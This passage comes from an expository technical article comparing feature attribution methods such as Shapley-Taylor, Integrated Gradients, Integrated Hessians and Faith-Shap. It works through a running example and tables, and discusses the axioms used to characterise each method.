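The weaker test does not imply interaction distribution. At order 2, a method can pass the weaker test while giving part of 6x₁x₂x₃ to single features. Interaction distribution forbids this, so the pairs must share all 6 units. Since the three features play the same role, each pair gets 2 by symmetry.

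This is the result of the Shapley-Taylor index, which Dhamdhere and colleagues derive from the axiom. For a group S with fewer than k features, the index is the joint effect of S when all other features are absent, which is its synergy. For a group of exactly k features, it is an average over contexts:

I_S = (k/n) · Σ δ_S(T) / C(n − 1, t)

The sum runs over all groups T of features outside S. As before, δ_S(T) is the joint effect of S when the features in T are present, and t is the number of features in T. C(n − 1, t) is the number of ways to choose t features from n − 1.

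The weights come from switching the features on in random order and measuring the joint effect of S when only the features that came before all of its members are on. In the running example, feature 3 comes before both feature 1 and feature 2 in a third of the orders. The joint effect of {1, 2} is 9 if feature 3 is already on and 3 otherwise, so the pair gets the average, 9 · 1/3 + 3 · 2/3 = 5. This equals the pair's own synergy of 3 plus a third of the trio's synergy of 6.

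The values depend on where the list stops:

| Group | Order 1 | Order 2 | Order 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| {1} | 5.5 | 2 | 2 |
| {2} | 2.5 | −1 | −1 |
| {3} | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| {1, 2} | no entry | 5 | 3 |
| {1, 3} | no entry | 2 | 0 |
| {2, 3} | no entry | 2 | 0 |
| {1, 2, 3} | no entry | no entry | 6 |

The first column contains the Shapley values, and the last contains the synergies. Feature 2 gets 2.5 in one column and −1 in the next, although the model, input and baseline are the same. Anyone who reports such values therefore has to state the order as well as the baseline.

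Dhamdhere and colleagues compare the Shapley-Taylor index to a Taylor series that stops after k terms, where k is the size of the largest groups scored. The lower-order terms describe the function near the starting point, and the last term includes everything that remains. Similarly, the scores for groups of k features also reflect interactions in larger groups, which Dhamdhere and colleagues accept. Raising k reduces this mixing but makes the explanation longer.

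Limiting the explanation to small groups also partly answers an objection to the full-order test. Critics objected that features 1 and 2 get zero as a pair in 6x₁x₂x₃, whereas at order 2 the pair gets 2. But a reader who sees 2 for each of the three pairs can't tell whether the function contains three separate pairwise interactions or one interaction that needs all three features.

### Equal shares or shares by exponent

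An attribution method that scores only single features must divide every joint effect, or synergy, among them. The Shapley value divides each synergy equally among the features in its group. It is the only linear attribution method that does so, because linearity and this rule together determine the attributions for every function.

Integrated Gradients also depends on how the function rises between the baseline and the input. If the function is a product of powers and the baseline is zero, each feature gets a share proportional to its exponent. For 3x₁²x₂, feature 1 gets two thirds and feature 2 gets one third, which are the 2 units and 1 unit given earlier.

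This is because all features grow by the same percentage at each point along the straight line from the baseline. A tiny percentage increase in x₁ raises x₁²x₂ by twice that percentage, while the same increase in x₂ raises it by that percentage. Feature 1 is therefore responsible for two thirds of the growth at every point on the line, and so for two thirds of the total. With a baseline other than zero, the rule applies to powers of the differences xᵢ − xᵢ'.

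Lundstrom and Razaviyayn illustrate the contrast with the function x₁¹⁰⁰x₂, a baseline of zeros and an input of (2, 2). The output rises from 0 at the baseline to 2¹⁰¹ at the input. The Shapley value gives half of this increase to each feature, while Integrated Gradients gives 100/101 to feature 1 and 1/101 to feature 2. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn call the equal split "unsophisticated" and consider the Integrated Gradients split much more equitable.

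The example is less decisive than it looks. If either feature is absent, the output is 0, so the two features matter equally when judged by presence and absence. The exponents also depend on how the features are encoded. Suppose a model calculates the volume of a cylinder, again with a baseline of zero. If its inputs are the radius and the height, the volume is πr²h, and Integrated Gradients attributes two thirds of it to the radius. If its inputs are the area of the base and the height, each gets half, even though the cylinder is the same. The Shapley value gives half to each input under either encoding.

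The equal split suits questions about what happens when features are present or absent, while the split by exponent suits questions about what drives the output as all features grow in proportion, provided the chosen scale is meaningful.

Most functions aren't single products, so Lundstrom and Razaviyayn add a continuity condition to extend the exponent rule. They consider analytic functions, which equal their Taylor series near every point, and expand them around the baseline. As more terms of the series are included, the attributions for the partial sum must approach those for the whole function. With this condition and linearity, a method's attributions for single products determine its attributions for every analytic function. Integrated Gradients is then the only method that divides the value of each product among its inputs in proportion to their exponents.

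Many networks with smooth activation functions are analytic, but networks with ReLU units or max operations aren't. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn point out that smooth functions can approximate those networks as closely as we like, but the uniqueness result covers only analytic functions.

### The dispute over the uniqueness of Integrated Gradients

The exponent rule is a recent answer to the older question of which axioms single out Integrated Gradients. In 2017, Sundararajan and his co-authors relied on a theorem from cost sharing about path methods, which add up the slopes along a route from the baseline to the input. According to the theorem, any method that satisfies completeness, linearity and the null feature axiom is a path method or an average of several. They then argued that the straight line is the only single route that always treats symmetric features alike.

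Even on their account, this does not rule out averages over several routes. The Shapley value is such an average, since each order of switching on the features is a route along the edges of a box.

The larger problem is that the theorem covers only cost functions, which never decrease. A small change to Integrated Gradients shows that the theorem fails for models in general. The modified method adds the synergy of {1, 2} to the attribution of feature 1 and subtracts it from that of feature 2. It is still complete and linear, and it satisfies the null feature axiom because the pair's synergy is zero whenever either feature is null.

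For x₁x₂, with a baseline of zeros and an input of ones, this method gives 1.5 to feature 1 and −0.5 to feature 2. Between the baseline and the input, the function never falls as either feature rises. Its slopes are therefore never negative along a path on which both features only increase, so no average over such paths can produce −0.5.

In 2022, Lundstrom, Huang and Razaviyayn identified the mismatch between the two kinds of function in *A rigorous study of integrated gradients method and extensions to internal neuron attributions*. They repaired the argument by adding an axiom, non-decreasing positivity, under which no attribution may be negative if the output never falls as the features move from the baseline towards the input. This axiom excludes the method just described. In 2023, Lundstrom and Razaviyayn's *Four Axiomatic Characterizations* gave four sets of axioms, each of which is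 satisfied only by Integrated Gradients within some class of methods.

These theorems soundly support the claim that Integrated Gradients is unique under certain assumptions, but each set of assumptions must include one that the Shapley value violates. The exponent rule is a clear example, because accepting it already means choosing Integrated Gradients for products, and the theorem extends that choice to other functions. *Higher-Order Feature Attribution* (2025) makes the safer claim that Integrated Gradients is "a particular method" that satisfies key axioms.

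### Methods that score pairs

Methods of order 2 can divide a synergy in the same two ways, and they also differ in whether single features get a share.

Recursive Shapley starts with the Shapley value of one feature, treats it as a function of the input, and calculates the Shapley values of that function. These values measure how much each feature contributed to the first feature's attribution. At order 2, the method assigns 1/s² of the value of a synergy of s features to each single feature in the group and 2/s² to each pair.

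Integrated Hessians, the method by Janizek and colleagues, does the same with Integrated Gradients. The value of a pair {i, j} is

2(xᵢ − xᵢ')(xⱼ − xⱼ') · ∫₀¹ ∫₀¹ st · (∂²F/∂xᵢ∂xⱼ)(x' + st(x − x')) ds dt

The second derivative measures how the slope in one feature changes as the other feature varies. Janizek and colleagues calculate feature j's contribution to feature i's attribution separately from feature i's contribution to feature j's. The two are equal for smooth functions, and Lundstrom and Razaviyayn add them, which gives the factor of 2. For a product of powers in which feature i has exponent mᵢ and the exponents add up to m, feature i gets mᵢ²/m² of the value and the pair of features i and j gets 2mᵢmⱼ/m².

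Both recursive methods, Integrated Hessians and Recursive Shapley, fail the weaker test. They assign a quarter of x₁x₂ to each feature and only half to the pair. Scoring larger groups doesn't fix this. At order 3, Recursive Shapley assigns only 2/9 of x₁x₂x₃ to the group of all three features, even though the explanation now includes a score for that group.

Lundstrom and Razaviyayn propose augmented versions that pass. These versions first assign each synergy of up to k features to its own group, then apply the recursion only to the rest of the function.

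They also propose Sum of Powers. Like Shapley-Taylor, it distributes synergies of more than k features only to groups of exactly k features, but it takes the exponents into account. For 6x₁⁴x₂x₃, Shapley-Taylor gives each pair 2, while Sum of Powers gives 2.5 to each pair that contains feature 1 and 1 to the pair {2, 3}. Sum of Powers also satisfies interaction distribution. Dhamdhere and colleagues' uniqueness theorem doesn't rule it out, because that theorem applies to features that are either present or absent, and exponents make no difference for such features.

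In *Faith-Shap*, Tsai, Yeh and Ravikumar object that interaction distribution gives smaller groups values that capture too little. At order 2, Shapley-Taylor gives a single feature only the effect it has when all other features are absent, even if it has large effects in other contexts. They instead choose the values that best predict the model's outputs. The prediction for F(x_S) is F(x') plus the values of all scored groups within S. The predictions must be exact at the baseline and the input, and the method minimises a weighted sum of squared errors at the points in between.

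For 6x₁x₂x₃, all single features must get the same value a, and all pairs the same value b. The prediction must be exact at the input, so 3a + 3b = 6 and b = 2 − a. The prediction is then a when one feature is present and 2a + b = a + 2 when two are, while the true output is 0 in both cases. With three features, Faith-Shap weights these points equally, so it minimizes a² + (a + 2)², which gives a = −1 and b = 3.

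Applied to the running example, the methods give:

| Method, order 2 | {1} | {2} | {3} | {1, 2} | {1, 3} | {2, 3} | Weaker test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley-Taylor | 2 | −1 | 0 | 5 | 2 | 2 | passes |
| Sum of Powers | 2 | −1 | 0 | 5 | 2 | 2 | passes |
| Faith-Shap | 1 | −2 | −1 | 6 | 3 | 3 | passes |
| Recursive Shapley | 3.42 | 0.42 | 0.67 | 2.83 | 1.33 | 1.33 | fails |
| Recursive Shapley, augmented | 2.67 | −0.33 | 0.67 | 4.33 | 1.33 | 1.33 | passes |
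| Integrated Hessians | 4 | 0 | 0.67 | 2.67 | 1.33 | 1.33 | fails |
| Integrated Hessians, augmented | 2.67 | −0.33 | 0.67 | 4.33 | 1.33 | 1.33 | passes |

Every row adds up to 10. Some rows match only because all exponents in 6x₁x₂x₃ are equal. When no synergy involves more than two features, a list of single features and pairs can predict the outputs exactly, so Faith-Shap passes the weaker test. It violates interaction distribution because it gives single features part of the trio's synergy.

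Faith-Shap's predictions have a lower total squared error than Shapley-Taylor's. With features 1 and 2 present, the output is 8, while Shapley-Taylor's values predict 10 and Faith-Shap's predict 9. Shapley-Taylor is exact for single features but too high by 2 for each of the three pairs, so its squared errors total 12. Faith-Shap is off by 1 for each of the three single features and three pairs, so its squared errors total 6.

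Faith-Shap gives feature 3 a value of −1, although switching this feature on never lowers the output. The −1 makes sense as a coefficient in an approximation, but it would mislead someone who reads it as the feature's contribution.

### Does it matter if a method fails?

Integrated Hessians gives feature 1 its own share of the credit for x₁x₂, although the feature has no effect alone. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn regard this as a flaw. Janizek and colleagues interpret the single-feature value as a main effect, meaning the feature's Integrated Gradients attribution minus its interactions. They also require this value to equal the whole attribution if the feature interacts with no other.

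An advantage of their reading is that the list of pairs is a breakdown of the attributions. In the running example, adding half the value of each pair that contains feature 1 to the feature's own value of 4 gives 4 + 1.33 + 0.67 = 6, which is its Integrated Gradients attribution. The augmented version loses this property. The same calculation gives 2.67 + 2.17 + 0.67 = 5.5 (after rounding), which is the Shapley value, because splitting the synergy of 3x₁²x₂ in half ignores the exponents.

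But the single-feature values don't measure what a feature does by itself. For example, with a baseline of zeros and an input of ones, Integrated Hessians gives 4/9 to feature 1, 1/9 to feature 2 and 4/9 to the pair for both x₁²x₂ and (2x₁ − x₂ + 8x₁x₂)/9. Neither feature has any effect alone in the first function, but in the second, feature 1 alone raises the output by 2/9 and feature 2 alone lowers it by 1/9. Every method that passes the weaker test and satisfies completeness, linearity and the null feature axiom distinguishes the two functions.

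Integrated Hessians can also miss an interaction. For the function min(x₁, x₂), with baseline (0, 0) and input (1, 3), it assigns the pair a score of zero, although the pair's synergy is 1. The second derivative is zero except where x₁ = x₂, and the two are equal only at the baseline on the straight path to the input.

ReLU networks have the same difficulty because they consist of flat pieces joined at creases. Janizek and colleagues replace each ReLU with a smooth approximation, without retraining the network. This gives the method usable second derivatives, but how much it helps depends on the amount of smoothing. In the example of the smaller of two numbers, the pair's value approaches zero as the smooth function approaches the original.

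Their experiments show that Integrated Hessians can still find interactions. In one, they generated data with ten independent features and an outcome that was a weighted sum of 20 pairwise interactions. After training a network on these data, they removed the pairs that each method ranked highest, retrained the network and recorded how fast the error rose. They repeated this for five kinds of interaction, including products, minima and maxima. According to the text, Integrated Hessians beat all existing methods every time, though the caption for one of the five excludes a sampled version of the Shapley interaction index from this claim.

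This benchmark can't show whether failing the weaker test matters, because it uses only the ranking of the pairs. If all interactions are products of two features, Integrated Hessians gives each pair half of its synergy, which leaves the ranking unchanged. The failure would appear in the single-feature values, which the benchmark doesn't use.

Speed is a better argument for the method. Janizek and colleagues timed it on networks with up to 500 features, explaining 1,000 inputs each time. They estimated that the sampled Shapley interaction index would need about 1,000 hours at 500 features. Methods that evaluate the model separately for each pair slow down as the number of pairs grows, while graphics processors can calculate many second derivatives in parallel. For someone who wants to find promising pairs in a large model, speed may matter more than the weaker test. Someone who wants to report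 what each feature does alone should use a method that passes it, preferably one that also satisfies interaction distribution.

### Interactions much larger than the groups scored

In models of text or images, an interaction may involve far more than three features. Suppose a pure interaction of ten features raises the output by 1, and the method scores only single features and pairs. The method then divides the credit among the 45 pairs of those features.

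| Method, order 2 | Each feature | Each pair | All features | All pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley-Taylor | 0 | 0.022 | 0 | 1 |
| Recursive Shapley, augmented | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.10 | 0.90 |
| Faith-Shap | −0.145 | 0.055 | −1.45 | 2.45 |

Lundstrom and Razaviyayn suggest methods like Shapley-Taylor for finding strong interactions of size k, and recursive methods for emphasising interactions of all sizes up to k. This choice makes little difference for large synergies. When k = 2, Recursive Shapley gives single features a total of only 1/s of a synergy of s features, so pairs get 90% of a ten-feature synergy. Faith-Shap differs much more, because it gives pairs over twice the actual change and offsets the excess with negative values for single features.

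With any of these methods, a pair's value combines its own synergy with a share of the synergy of every larger group that contains it. A high value may therefore mean that the two features interact strongly, or that the pair belongs to many large groups. Computing the pair's synergy, which takes only four model outputs, distinguishes the two cases. In the running example, Shapley-Taylor gives {1, 3} a value of 2 at order 2. The pair's synergy is 0, so its entire value comes from the interaction with feature 2.
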